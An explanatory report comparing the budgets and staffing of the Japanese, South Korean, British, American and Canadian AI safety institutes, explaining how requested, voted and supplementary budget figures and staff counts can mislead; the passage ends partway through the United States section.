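# Budgets and staff of the Japanese and Korean AI safety institutes compared with those of the UK, the US and Canada

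## The five institutes and how their money and staff are counted

An AI safety institute is a state-backed body that tests AI systems, develops ways of testing them and advises government on their risks. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in November 2023. Japan followed in February 2024, and South Korea and Canada in November of that year. In *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, the think tank IAPS groups the British, American and Japanese institutes together as technical bodies inside government, with a mandate for the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers. The five institutes' accounts differ, however, because each institute's host usually determines who employs the staff and whose accounts record the spending. The British and Canadian institutes sit in ministries, the Japanese one in a public agency, the Korean one in a research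 institute and the American one in a standards agency.

### Japan and South Korea

The Japanese government founded the Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) nine months after the G7 countries agreed to the Hiroshima AI Process, a round of talks on the governance of advanced AI. J-AISI's secretariat is housed in IPA, a public agency under the industry ministry (METI) and the Digital Agency. IPA was long called the Information-technology Promotion Agency. The Japan AI Safety Institute (2026) calls it the Innovation Platform Agency in slides from July 2026, but one slide keeps the older name, as does the OECD's *Japan AI Safety Institute (AISI Japan)* (2026), a database entry from the same month. J-AISI's stated task is to help the government by studying AI safety, developing evaluation methods and preparing standards. It is also Japan's hub for AI safety and works towards agreement with its counterparts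 abroad.

Twelve ministries and agencies and five related organisations take part in J-AISI, which has described itself as a "virtual organization". The twelve include the Cabinet Secretariat, whose National Security Secretariat and National Cybersecurity Office are listed separately but count as one. The five organisations are IPA, the National Institute of Informatics and three national research bodies, RIKEN, AIST and NICT. A council under the Cabinet Office reviews government policy on AI safety. A steering committee, which J-AISI's director chairs, assesses the institute's projects, and the secretariat in IPA carries them out. A ministry can sit on the council without funding the secretariat or lending it staff, so the total of seventeen participants is a poor guide to J-AISI's size. So is the membership of the working group under the steering committee, where more than 30 organisations,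 mainly from the private sector, discuss how to evaluate AI in fields such as robotics and healthcare.

The secretariat's team structure has changed. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026), dated 31 March, lists six teams: strategy and planning, framework, technology, security, standards, and utilization. The July slides show three: strategy and planning, evaluation and research, and security. J-AISI defines AI safety broadly enough to include fairness, privacy and transparency, and much of its staff's work is something other than testing. They help METI update guidelines for business, for example, and have written a guide for companies that appoint a chief AI officer. J-AISI's headcount is therefore well above the number of people who test models.

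The Korean AI Safety Institute (Korea AISI) opened as a unit of the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a government-funded research institute under the science ministry (MSIT). ETRI lists it among its laboratories and divisions, and Korea AISI's page *AISI Career* sends job applicants to ETRI's recruitment site. The National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, a month after the institute opened, and the act took effect on 22 January 2026. It provides for an AI safety institute in Article 12 (Ministry of Science and ICT, 2026). *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (Lee, 2026) explains that the science minister is to establish, designate or operate the institute. On Lee's wording, the minister may designate an existing body, so the act does not by itself make a unit of ETRI a separate legal person.

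Korea AISI describes its task in *Creating a Better Future with Safe and Trustworthy AI* as evaluating the risks of AI models and systems and researching ways to prevent and reduce them. Its *Organization* chart shows three sections that share this work, plus a research support section. The policy section handles policy research, international partners and national security risks. The framework section classifies risks, runs evaluations and builds the infrastructure for them, while the research section plans and carries out more basic studies. As in Japan, the remit includes more than testing. Korea AISI's *Vision & Mission* also lists safety consulting for Korean companies and studies of how AI affects the economy and employment. When the reporter 정 (2026) visited for the newspaper *Electronic Times*, the institute was working in Seongnam, south of Seoul, under its original name, and staff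 demonstrated a platform for evaluating models (*AI도 '스트레스 테스트' 한다*).

### The United Kingdom, the United States and Canada

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). It was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. It has no separate legal identity, and its money comes from DSIT's budget. Its *About* page describes it as a research organisation that tests leading AI systems before their public release, informs policymakers in Britain and allied governments, and looks for remedies through its own research and grants. The Japan AI Safety Institute presents the British model as a way to unify policy and technical decisions within one ministry. In Japan, the Cabinet Office and the ministries set the policy, and J-AISI investigates and develops methods on their instructions.

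The American institute is an office of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a standards agency in the Department of Commerce. It started as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 the department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US CAISI) and made it industry's main point of contact in the federal government for testing commercial AI systems. Its evaluations concentrate on national security risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. NIST suits an institute of this type because it develops measurement methods and voluntary standards and does not regulate. But NIST is much larger than US CAISI and has many other duties, so its totals may not show US CAISI's money and staff separately.

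Canada's institute has the same initials as the American one, so "Canadian CAISI" is the clearer name for it. The federal government announced it on 12 November 2024. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED) leads the institute and draws on outside research bodies, according to the department's *Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*. The OECD's *Canadian AI Safety Institute (CAISI Canada)* (2026) also places it within ISED. According to a Government of Canada *Question Period Note*, a briefing for ministers, the government's aim is to advance scientific understanding of the risks of the most advanced AI systems and to provide tools against those risks.

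Law360's *Canada launches new Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* describes two research streams. In one, ISED funds the research organisation CIFAR through a contribution agreement, a federal payment with conditions attached, and Canadian and foreign experts choose their own research questions. In the other, the National Research Council of Canada (NRC), the government's research agency, carries out government-directed projects, for example on cybersecurity or with other countries' institutes. Brooks (2024), writing for CIFAR on the day of the launch, describes the same division. A researcher on a Canadian CAISI project may work for the ministry, the NRC or a university, so any staff figure for the institute needs a note of which of these it includes.

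The British and American institutes have dropped "safety" from their names, so a search of budget papers under only one name can miss a year of funding. The Japanese, Korean and Canadian institutes have kept the word. The international network to which all five belong dropped it in December 2025, when it changed its name from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

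### What a budget figure can mean

The amounts a government requests, approves and spends often differ. The ministry's request is often the easiest figure to find, because ministries publish requests with a description of each project, and newspapers report them. The legislature may then approve a smaller or larger sum. The institute may spend less than that if hiring or a contract is delayed, and carry the rest forward where the rules allow. If the word "requested" is left out when a figure is repeated, as easily happens in translation, readers will mistake the request for the budget.

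Japan's parliament passes a main budget for each fiscal year, called the initial budget, and usually a supplementary budget during the year. Agencies often spend the supplementary money in the following year. Because the supplement does not recur automatically, an institute with a flat initial budget can grow on supplementary money and then shrink without a vote to cut its funding. Adding the two budgets gives the money voted in a year, which may be quite different from the money the institute could use in that year.

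The length of the period a budget covers matters just as much. Governments often announce programmes by their total over several years, while legislatures mostly vote on funding one year at a time. Comparing a five-year total with another country's annual budget makes the first institute look five times richer than it is. Dividing the total by five helps, but it assumes even spending, which is rare in new institutes because they need time to recruit.

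An institute's own budget pays for its staff, equipment, travel and purchases, but a programme that names the institute may fund another organisation, such as a university or a national laboratory working on a related problem. When an institute sits inside a larger public agency, its share of the agency's money may not be listed separately. A ministry typically supports such an agency through an operating grant, which covers the agency's running costs and its tasks. Some resources never appear in an institute's budget. The AI Security Institute, for example, lists its annual funding separately from its priority access to publicly funded computing, which is very valuable to people who test large models.

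An institute spends only part of its own budget on in-house evaluation, which is testing that its staff design and run. It may also pay for contracted work, which it specifies and an outside body delivers, such as a test dataset, a survey or a piece of software, and for external research grants, which support projects that outside researchers have proposed. If a budget paper puts salaries, contracts and grants in one line, the total doesn't show how much testing the institute can do itself. Canada's spending is hard to sort into these categories. The CIFAR stream is close to a research grant. The NRC stream stays inside the federal government and follows the government's directions, but another agency's staff do the work, so it is not strictly in-house.

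### What a staff figure can mean

Headcount is the number of people, whatever their hours. Full-time equivalent adjusts for hours worked, so two half-time staff count as one. The figures also depend on which kinds of staff are included. An employee has a contract with the institute or its host. A secondee is on loan for a fixed time from a ministry or another employer. Someone with a concurrent post works for the institute while keeping a job in another unit or organisation.

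A hypothetical institute might list 30 staff. Eight are its own full-time employees, two are full-time secondees from a ministry, and 20 hold concurrent posts and spend a quarter of their working week at the institute. It could accurately report its staff as 30 by headcount, 15 in full-time equivalents (ten full-time staff plus the equivalent of five from the concurrent posts), or eight if it counts only its own employees.

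Neither headcount nor full-time equivalents show who pays the salaries. If the home employers keep paying the secondees and the people with concurrent posts, the invented institute's budget covers only eight salaries. Dividing that budget by 30 would then understate the funding per person and leave out what the ministries contribute. If the institute reimburses the home employers, the same staff cost it far more.

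Some senior staff hold other posts at the same time, in the UK as well as in Japan and Korea. Akiko Murakami, J-AISI's executive director, is also group chief data officer of the insurance group Sompo Holdings, and Jade Leung, UK AISI's chief technology officer, is also the British prime minister's AI adviser. The institutes' published staff counts also cover different groups. J-AISI includes full-time and part-time personnel in one figure, while UK AISI gives a figure for technical staff and mentions its policy, operations and strategy teams separately. Comparing the two figures would therefore compare a whole secretariat with part of an institute.

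### Fiscal years

The five countries do not share a financial calendar, and they label their years differently.

| Country | Fiscal year | Period covered by the label "2026" |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | April to March, with the label of the starting year | April 2026 to March 2027 |
| South Korea | Calendar year | January to December 2026 |
| United Kingdom | April to March, usually with both years in the label | April 2026 to March 2027, as 2026–27 |
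| United States | October to September, with the label of the closing year | October 2025 to September 2026 |
| Canada | April to March, usually with both years in the label | April 2026 to March 2027, as 2026–27 |

The fiscal years of Japan, the United Kingdom and Canada cover the same months. South Korea's 2026 budget year overlaps Japan's fiscal 2026 by nine months, and the American fiscal 2026 overlaps it by six. Staff counts need the same care because each describes a single date. J-AISI's annual report is dated 31 March 2026, the last day of Japan's fiscal 2025, when Korea was already a quarter of the way through its 2026 budget year. Japanese supplementary budgets complicate the comparison most. If parliament passes one in December, it counts towards the fiscal year ending the following March, although much of the work it funds may start only after that year ends.

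## Budget papers in Japan and Korea, 2024 to 2026

Japan has paid for the growth of J-AISI mainly out of supplementary budgets. The two main amounts were ¥380 million in the fiscal 2024 supplementary budget and a total of ¥8.8 billion, about 23 times as much, in the fiscal 2025 one, according to a Cabinet Office paper of 7 April 2026 on strengthening the institute, *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (内閣府, 2026). The evidence for South Korea is a statement by Korea AISI's director about 2026 and government-wide totals, of which the institute can only be a very small part.

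In the order in which the Japanese government drew them up, the amounts that bear on J-AISI are these:

| Budget | Amount | What the amount covers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2024 supplementary | ¥380 million | J-AISI | Voted |
| Fiscal 2025 initial | ¥600 million | A whole heading on AI safety, under which J-AISI is the central body | Voted |
| Fiscal 2026 request | ¥680 million | A new Cabinet Office item on the security of AI agents, with J-AISI and other bodies | Requested |
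| Fiscal 2025 supplementary | ¥8.8 billion | Strengthening J-AISI, including research at a partner institute | Voted |
| Fiscal 2026 initial | ¥1.1 billion | A whole heading on AI governance, with no J-AISI item among the main measures | Voted |

Only the two supplementary amounts are specifically for J-AISI, and the larger one also covers work that another institute does. None of the five amounts is a record of money spent.

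### The first year and the fiscal 2024 supplement

J-AISI started without a budget request of its own. Japanese ministries submit their requests for the next fiscal year at the end of August. Fumio Kishida, then prime minister, gave the instruction that led to the institute in December 2023, more than three months after the requests for fiscal 2024. IPA presumably met the first costs from its existing operating grant. If so, the amount would be in IPA's own plan and accounts for that year, not in any national list of AI measures.

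The first identifiable money came through BRIDGE, a Cabinet Office programme that allocates money from a central science and innovation fund to ministries for projects that bring research closer to practical use. On 23 January 2025 the programme's governing board allocated ¥14.01 billion from the fiscal 2024 supplementary budget to seven measures on the safety of generative AI, one of which was J-AISI's, according to the Cabinet Office's *令和６年度補正予算措置分 研究開発とSociety 5.0との橋渡しプログラム（BRIDGE）の実施方針* (2025). If the ¥380 million is that measure's allocation, as the dates and the route of the money suggest, the institute received under 3 percent of a package named for AI safety.

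METI's *AI安全性確保に関する調査・分析・普及展開事業* (経済産業省, 2025) sets out J-AISI's plan for surveys, analysis and dissemination. The Cabinet Office transfers the money to METI, which pays it to IPA as part of the operating grant, and J-AISI spends it there, partly on contracts with companies. The plan has three strands: building the network with foreign institutes, surveying AI safety policy and practice, and bringing together evaluation methods from different fields. The international strand is a real burden for a small secretariat. A few months earlier, the think tank CSIS had warned in *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) that such collaboration takes staff time and capacity, and possibly money, from every partner.

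The other six measures went to other bodies and included research at NICT on checking text generated by language models, a language model for Japanese medicine, AI services for disaster victims, and generative AI for offshore fish farming. J-AISI exchanged information with these projects and its director advised on the whole package, but the projects' money did not go to J-AISI. Attributing the ¥14.01 billion to the institute would overstate this part of its funding by a factor of about 37.

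### The fiscal 2025 supplement

Japan's cabinet adopted a large economic package in November 2025, and the supplementary budget that followed included ¥34.1 billion for AI research and use under the AI Act, which parliament had passed in May. The Cabinet Office's *「強い経済」を実現する総合経済対策* (2026), a catalogue of the package's measures, divides this budget line into five items. The two that involve J-AISI are a "fundamental strengthening" of the institute, and trials and research on the safety of AI in robotics and similar fields. The other three are generative AI for regional banks, AI for shipyards, and methods for evaluating self-driving software.

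The catalogue lists ¥34.1 billion beside each of the five measures, with a note that the measure is only part of that sum. This is standard practice in Japanese budget papers, but it easily misleads readers. A search for J-AISI's name brings up an entry marked "341" (in units of ¥100 million), nearly four times what the institute's programme received, and only the small note shows that the figure covers more than that programme.

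The ¥8.8 billion is the Cabinet Office's own total for strengthening J-AISI. Officials list four uses in the April paper:

- methods for evaluating AI, mainly the safety of its output in Japanese, for companies and others to use;
- safety guidelines and checking tools for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks of several steps with little supervision;
- research on the safety of robots that work alongside people, which the national research institute AIST carries out, together with guidelines and preparation for international standards;
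- a study of how to test frontier models, agents and "physical AI" (AI that controls robots and other machines) before release, as a step towards a dedicated test bed.

These uses correspond well to three budget lines. The Cabinet Office's *経済対策におけるＡＩ施策について（令和７年度 補正予算）*, a one-page summary of AI measures in the supplementary budget, lists the strengthening of J-AISI, safety rules for physical AI, and a survey for a physical-AI test bed, all within the ¥34.1 billion. METI manages the first two, and the summary attributes the survey to the Cabinet Office alone.

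The BRIDGE board allocated ¥30.21 billion to five measures on 22 January 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's *令和7年度補正予算措置分 研究開発とSociety 5.0との橋渡しプログラム（BRIDGE）の実施方針* (2026). These are evidently the five measures in the catalogue, which do not include the test-bed survey. That leaves about ¥3.9 billion of the ¥34.1 billion. If the survey's money comes from the same line, the survey received at most that amount, and the two METI measures account for at least ¥4.9 billion of the ¥8.8 billion.

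The transport ministry (国土交通省) lists ¥15 billion, about half of the BRIDGE allocation, for the shipyard project, which is unrelated to J-AISI. Almost all of that money is for a maritime research institute. The remaining ¥15.2 billion is a loose upper limit for the two METI measures, which have to share it with the regional banks and the self-driving software. An ¥8.8 billion programme fits within that limit, but these figures don't show the exact division. That should be in the table of the board's decision, which sets an allocation and a period for each measure.

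### How much of the ¥8.8 billion reaches J-AISI

METI's plans for the two measures both date from January 2026. Under *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）の抜本的機能強化の推進* (経済産業省, 2026), the plan for strengthening the institute, all the money goes through IPA, J-AISI's host, by the same route as a year before. IPA again passes some of it, possibly much of it, to private companies under contract.

METI instead funds the robotics measure through two separate operating grants, according to *AIロボティクス分野等の安全性に係る事業実証・研究開発事業* (経済産業省, 2026). One goes to IPA for J-AISI's working groups with industry, its contacts abroad and the revision of the government's AI guidelines for business. The other goes directly to AIST for research on robots, and AIST may pass some of it on to universities and companies. METI's flow chart shows that J-AISI receives AIST's reports but does not handle its funding, although the April paper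 describes AIST's work as commissioned research, which could suggest that J-AISI pays for it.

The ¥8.8 billion is therefore best read as the budget of a programme built around J-AISI. The institute's own budget excludes AIST's share. It may also exclude the cost of the test-bed survey, if the Cabinet Office pays for that directly instead of passing the money to IPA.

Part of the 23-fold increase from fiscal 2024 to fiscal 2025 comes from a broader count. The Cabinet Office's table gives J-AISI's fiscal 2024 budget as ¥380 million. That year's BRIDGE package funded research on strengthening AI safety separately from J-AISI, as a METI measure. The fiscal 2025 figure of ¥8.8 billion includes similar research at AIST. How much of the increase this explains depends on AIST's grant, but the increase would remain very large on any plausible division. If AIST and the survey together took half of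 the ¥8.8 billion, J-AISI's part would still be more than eleven times the ¥380 million.

METI's timetable for the fiscal 2024 money runs from January 2025 to March 2026, and its timetables for the fiscal 2025 money run from January 2026 to March 2027. Both supplements therefore cover fifteen months, of which only the first three fall in the fiscal year they are named after. Most of the ¥380 million for fiscal 2024 was thus for use in fiscal 2025, and most of the ¥8.8 billion for fiscal 2025 is for use in fiscal 2026.

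Part of the fifteen months goes to contracts and procedures, which come first in METI's timetable for strengthening J-AISI. By the end, the ministry expects a guide and a testing tool for AI agents, three published datasets, a program for evaluating AI systems, and a scheme for certifying them. The robotics plan adds an industry guideline by the middle of fiscal 2026 and trials by AIST on four products or services. METI didn't give an amount for any of these, so the cost of a dataset or a tool can't be worked out from the plans.

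### Money for neighbouring programmes

Several Japanese programmes fund work close to J-AISI's but do not fund J-AISI itself. The largest in the fiscal 2025 supplementary budget is a ¥38.3 billion communications ministry project at NICT, one of the five organisations that take part in J-AISI. According to the catalogue of the economic package, the project will prepare large amounts of Japanese-language training data for AI developers and build a platform that can evaluate AI systems as they change. J-AISI plans to draw on NICT for evaluation work. But the project's budget is more than four times that of the whole J-AISI programme, it comes from another ministry, and an unstated portion of it pays for training data.

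The same supplement includes ¥4.69 billion for the education ministry's research programme on the transparency and reliability of generative AI models. J-AISI can also use this work. According to the Cabinet Office's April paper, the National Institute of Informatics prepared a dataset to make the output of Japanese language models safer, and J-AISI provided it to other countries under its own name. J-AISI's budget did not pay for the dataset, though international readers would have no reason to suspect this.

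The Cabinet Office judged that J-AISI had lacked the resources to build evaluation tools or evaluate models by itself, and had not become the command centre for the national research bodies that have the expertise. It gave the shortage of people and money as the reason. METI also called J-AISI's staff and budget weak in its plan for the institute. Both offices were making a case for more money or justifying money they had just obtained, so they had a stake in these judgements, but the ¥380 million makes them easy to believe.

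### The initial budgets

The initial budgets contain much less information about J-AISI. For fiscal 2025, the Cabinet Office's *AI関連の主要な施策について（令和７年度予算）* lists ¥600 million for ensuring that AI is safe and secure. J-AISI appears under that heading as the central body for work with other ministries and countries. The heading also covers research on responses to risk and studies of how Japan should regulate AI, so J-AISI's share is only part of the ¥600 million. J-AISI may also have funding outside this total, because the Cabinet Office omits measures when it cannot separate the AI component from a larger sum. This is likely to affect an institute funded through its host's operating grant.

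The request for fiscal 2026 was more definite. *令和８年度ＡＩ関連予算について*, the Cabinet Office's summary of ministries' budget requests, lists a new Cabinet Office item of ¥680 million to support security in the use of AI agents and similar systems, through the cooperation of J-AISI and related bodies. The money is for a project in which J-AISI is one of several participants, and it could include other work, since the item's title ends in "etc."

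The ¥680 million request was not budgeted in that form. The Cabinet Office's *令和8年度ＡＩ関連予算について*, which has the same title as the request paper but shows the budget, gives ¥1.1 billion for all of AI governance. About ¥800 million of this is for the education ministry's research on transparency, and about ¥100 million is for Cabinet Office studies under the AI Act. That leaves roughly ¥200 million for everything else, or at most ¥350 million allowing for rounding. The item that includes J-AISI is not listed among the main measures, and the full ¥680 million would exceed the amount left.

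The government probably moved the work into the supplementary budget. METI wrote in January 2026 that it was bringing forward its plan to strengthen J-AISI, and the guides and tools for AI agents in that plan closely resemble the subject of the earlier request. Funding for the education ministry's transparency research followed the same pattern. The ministry requested ¥2.79 billion for fiscal 2026, then received ¥4.69 billion in the supplementary budget and about ¥800 million in the initial fiscal 2026 budget. Neither case is proof, but adding the ¥680 million to the ¥8.8 billion very likely counts the same work twice, and it also combines a requested amount with an approved one.

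Japan now funds AI governance in general mainly through one-off supplementary budgets. This category received ¥24 billion in the fiscal 2025 supplement and ¥1.1 billion in the fiscal 2026 initial budget, or about 0.2% of that initial budget's AI spending. Governance received little in the initial budget even though total AI spending there rose from ¥196.9 billion in fiscal 2025 to ¥502.7 billion in fiscal 2026. A single METI project to develop foundation models for robots and other physical AI received ¥387.3 billion, more than the entire increase.

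The next initial budget, for fiscal 2027, will show whether J-AISI gets a regular budget line. Ministries submitted their requests at the end of August 2026. The cabinet normally adopts a draft budget in late December and parliament votes by the end of March, so any fiscal 2027 amount published before the vote is a request or a draft. The relevant papers are the METI and Cabinet Office budget requests and, after the vote, IPA's plan for the year, which should show how much of its operating grant it sets aside for J-AISI.

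Actual spending will appear later still. IPA's accounts for fiscal 2025 cover most of the period in which J-AISI could use the ¥380 million. Its accounts for fiscal 2026, which close at the end of March 2027, will cover most of the period for the ¥8.8 billion. Japanese public agencies record unused operating grants as a liability, so a large balance there would be a sign that J-AISI or its contractors had fallen behind. METI's yearly project review sheets also compare budgets with actual spending and often name the main recipients.

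### One-off money and permanent staff

Supplementary funding suits purchases the institute pays for once, such as a dataset or a piece of software. Even a large supplementary sum is a poor basis for hiring permanent staff, because each employee costs roughly the same every year for decades.

Suppose J-AISI wanted to employ 30 evaluators at ¥15 million a year each, including pensions and other costs. The bill would be ¥450 million a year. Compared with ¥8.8 billion this is a small amount, and in fiscal 2026 the institute could find it if the terms of the programme allowed. From April 2027, when METI's timetables end, it would need another ¥450 million every year. That is more than the entire fiscal 2024 supplement, and about two fifths of what the fiscal 2026 initial budget gives to AI governance across all ministries. (The salary is invented for the illustration, but halving it would not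 change the conclusion much.)

IPA receives the money as an operating grant, which can in principle pay salaries as well as contracts. The main obstacle to permanent hiring is that the money is temporary, because the Cabinet Office transfers it to METI for a project with set deliverables and an end date. A careful manager in that position would sign contracts with companies, offer fixed-term posts, and ask ministries to lend staff whose salaries and careers someone else guarantees. J-AISI relies on outside companies and secondees at least partly because of how the government funds it.

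J-AISI has had two supplementary budgets in a row, the second about 23 times the size of the first. A third may seem likely, but an institute that doesn't know whether it will receive ¥400 million or ¥9 billion each winter can hardly offer someone a career, even if it can plan purchases around the money. The government's plans also extend past the current funding. The roadmap in the April paper runs to fiscal 2028 and shows J-AISI's staff still growing then, well over a year after the present programme ends.

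### The proposal for joint supervision and a steady grant

The governing Liberal Democratic Party had identified this problem before the money arrived. On 19 December 2025, its committee on AI and digital policy issued a five-point emergency proposal, *ＡＩセーフティ・インスティテュート（ＡＩＳＩ）の機能強化に係る緊急提言* (自民党, 2025). In the fourth point, the party wanted the Cabinet Office, as the headquarters of AI policy, to become a joint supervisor of J-AISI's work, and wanted both the Cabinet Office and METI to pay the institute stable operating grants. The party cited the institute's wider duties and its need for full-time staff.

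The Cabinet Office coordinates AI policy and provides most of J-AISI's project money, but it has to send that money through METI, which supervises IPA. If the Cabinet Office supervised IPA jointly with METI, it could presumably request a grant for J-AISI in its own initial budget and pay it directly. Sharing responsibility for the institute's results might make both ministries less willing to let the funding lapse, but it could equally lead each to expect the other to pay. The party seems to have foreseen this risk, since it asked for grants from both.

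The same day, Prime Minister Takaichi Sanae ordered a fundamental strengthening of J-AISI and set a staffing target, with ministries, universities and industry all to contribute people. The excerpt of her instructions that the Cabinet Office published does not mention joint supervision or a stable grant for the institute, so the grant remained a party proposal.

By April 2026, the Cabinet Office had written that the government needed to examine the proposal for joint supervision and stable funding from the Cabinet Office, METI and others, with spring 2026 as the target. It noted that joint supervision requires a change in the law, probably to the statute that establishes IPA and determines which ministers oversee it. The Cabinet Office referred to stable financial resources, which is slightly less specific than the operating grants the party had requested.

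The Cabinet Office attached the legal condition only to joint supervision. METI already supervises IPA and pays it an operating grant, so it could request a larger regular amount for J-AISI in any initial budget without parliament amending the law. The legislation affects who is in charge and how Cabinet Office money reaches the institute. Whether J-AISI can count on its income depends on whether the fiscal 2027 initial budget includes a substantial recurring sum for it. Even then, "stable" would describe an expectation, since parliament votes operating grants one year at a time.

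### South Korea

Korea AISI cannot have had a line in South Korea's original 2024 budget. The National Assembly votes the budget before the calendar year begins, and the government announced its plan for an institute at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, as CSIS notes. The institute opened that November, a few weeks before the fiscal year ended. MSIT or ETRI must have funded the start-up from existing money or through a change to the budget during the year. The 2025 budget was the first in which the government could plan for the institute.

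Kim Myuhng-joo, the director of Korea's AI Safety Institute, gave an interview to the regulatory news service MLex in October 2025. *Global AI safety bodies shifting focus to security risks* (Yoo, 2025) reports that the institute planned to use sharply increased funding in 2026 to expand its testing capacity and deepen partnerships with groups such as Scale AI, an American company that supplies data and evaluations to AI developers.

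When Kim gave the interview on 22 October, the 2026 budget was still a proposal, so Kim was describing money that the government had asked for. The Korean government sends its budget proposal to the National Assembly at the beginning of September, and the Assembly has until 2 December to vote on it. The statement is good evidence that MSIT wanted the institute to grow, but it does not show what the institute received. "Sharply increased" could mean half as much again or several times as much.

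Some of the new money might go to testing capacity, such as computers and staff inside ETRI. Kim also mentioned Scale AI, and a partnership with a company might cost nothing or might involve a contract that sends part of the increase abroad. As in Japan, the institute's own team of evaluators may not grow in proportion to its budget.

National totals for AI in Korea are easy to find but reveal little about the institute. The government allocated a record 9.9 trillion won to AI projects for 2026, nearly three times as much as the year before, according to MLex's *South Korea sets record AI budget, accelerates AI foundation-model development* (2025). Much of the ministry's programme for that year concerns computing, including a national AI computing centre and a plan to secure 260,000 advanced processors. With total AI spending nearly tripling, an increase for the safety institute is unsurprising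 and is weak evidence of the priority the government gives to safety, since the institute's budget could double and still shrink as a share of the total.

Money Today's *'AI Budget Plan' Drafted by Government* reports that the State Council, Korea's cabinet, approved the 2027 budget proposal on 1 September 2026. The proposal allocates 29.6 trillion won to MSIT, including about 9.4 trillion won for AI, which is 84 percent more than in 2026. The main new projects listed include a national AI service open to everyone (250 billion won) and help for small and medium-sized companies in responding to AI threats (70 billion won). The article does not mention the safety institute.

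The budget line for the 70 billion won describes services for companies and does not assign the money to Korea AISI. The institute might well play a part, since it advises Korean companies on safety. The money is easily mistaken for the institute's budget because it comes from the institute's own ministry and concerns threats from AI. Research programmes on trustworthy AI in ETRI's other laboratories can be mistaken for the institute's budget in the same way.

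Korean figures also need a note on which version of a year's budget they refer to. Money Today measures the growth of the 2027 proposal against the 2026 *supplementary* budget, so the government had revised its spending during the year. The 2026 amount for a given programme may therefore have three versions: the government's proposal of September 2025, the amount the Assembly approved that December, and the amount after the 2026 supplementary budget. Kim's remark refers to the September proposal.

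The figure often repeated for Korea AISI, 10 to 20 billion won a year, should be treated as an unconfirmed order of magnitude until someone traces it to a budget line. A range is itself a reason for doubt, because a legislature votes a single amount for a named year. The range might cover two different years, for example if the budget doubled between 2025 and 2026, which would agree with Kim's statement. It might equally be someone's estimate, or the total of a research programme divided by its length.

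Some versions give the range as 10 to 20 million won, which is clearly an error. At the exchange rate MLex used for the national total, that is about 7,000 to 14,000 dollars, too little to employ one researcher for a year. A range of 10 to 20 billion won would be about 7 to 14 million dollars, a believable budget for a small research unit. The top of that range would be 0.2 percent of Korea's AI budget for 2026.

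Three sets of Korean documents would show the amounts. MSIT's project-by-project budget explanations give the previous year's amount beside the new one and should show whether the institute has its own project or shares one. The National Assembly's science committee reviews the ministry's proposal, and its record of recommended changes would show any difference between the requested and voted amounts. ETRI's budget and accounts would show what the host received and spent. If ETRI reports the institute only as part of a larger division, the project explanations are the better source. The name to look for in them is 인공지능안전연구소 or its shorter form, AI안전연구소.

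## Budget papers in the UK, the US and Canada

British and American budget papers name the institute and give a sum for it, so they are easier to use than the Korean ones. Most mistakes in reading them are about the period a figure covers or whether it has been approved. The best-known British figure, £100 million, was never an annual budget. The American papers for fiscal 2027 contain a request and a committee's recommendation that differ by $12 million, and neither is law. Canada's C$50 million is a five-year total.

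### The United Kingdom

The government announced the £100 million in April 2023 as start-up money for a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. The taskforce was meant to help Britain build and adopt these models as well as make them safe, so part of its original purpose was closer to industrial policy than to testing. In November 2023 the government turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute.

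The £100 million was an initial sum, not an annual budget, for a body that still had to recruit, buy equipment and sign contracts, which takes more than one financial year. When ministers launched the institute, they separately promised to continue the taskforce's 2024–25 level of funding each year until the end of the decade, as long as the institute could show that it still needed the money. Treating the £100 million as a yearly budget would imply that the institute had lost a third of its money by 2025–26, and there is no good reason to think so.

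Year-by-year figures for UK AISI begin with the research and development plans that DSIT (2025) published on 30 October 2025. The department planned £66 million for 2025–26 and £60 million a year from 2026–27 to 2029–30. The UK government publicised the four-year total of £240 million in its announcement of the wider research settlement, which also listed the sums for the Met Office and the national academies. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* had already reported the £240 million as part of £2 billion for the government's AI action plan.

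The £240 million planned for the four years to 2029–30 is more than the old £100 million, but it is a small cut in annual funding. Four more years at the 2025–26 level would have cost £264 million, so the plan cuts the annual budget by about 9 percent and then holds it flat in cash. DSIT describes the money as enough to maintain current operations in its note on the budget line. If prices rose by 2 percent a year, the £60 million of 2029–30 would buy what £56.5 million buys in 2026–27. DSIT's research budget as a whole, by contrast, is due to grow faster than inflation.

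These are plans, and DSIT asks readers to treat them as a guide. The department can move money between years when a project runs late and take money from programmes that underspend. UK AISI is a directorate of the department and has no accounts of its own. A figure for what it actually spent in 2025–26 would have to come from the department's accounts, which DSIT (2026) published on 14 July 2026, or from a minister's written answer to a member of parliament.

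By the end of July 2026, ministers had announced a reorganisation of departments that would move UK AISI into the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, according to Computer Weekly. DSIT had planned the £60 million for 2026–27. If the institute moves during the year, its spending will probably be split between two departments' accounts, and a reader who looks only at those of DSIT's successor could mistake the transfer for a cut. It is unclear whether the new host will keep to the plan for the later years.

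The plans also cover only research and development. British departments budget separately for administration, and that budget may well include UK AISI's share of the cost of DSIT's buildings, lawyers, recruiters and finance staff. The department could class policy staff's salaries as either research and development or administration.

The institute's £66 million budget is a weak guide to how much testing its own staff do, although it plainly leaves room for a large team. DSIT's annual report for 2025–26 puts the technical staff at over 100. If each cost £150,000 a year with pension and other charges, a figure made up for illustration, 100 of them would cost £15 million, less than a quarter of the budget. Even at twice that cost, they would take less than half. The rest has to pay for the policy and operations teams, computing that the institute buys for itself, contracts, and grants such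 as those of the £5 million scheme in Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*.

### The United States

Congress first specified an amount for the American institute in March 2024, more than five months into fiscal 2024. The explanatory statement that accompanied the spending law allowed NIST to use up to $10 million from its research account to establish what was then the US AI Safety Institute. Congress has not created a separate account for the institute.

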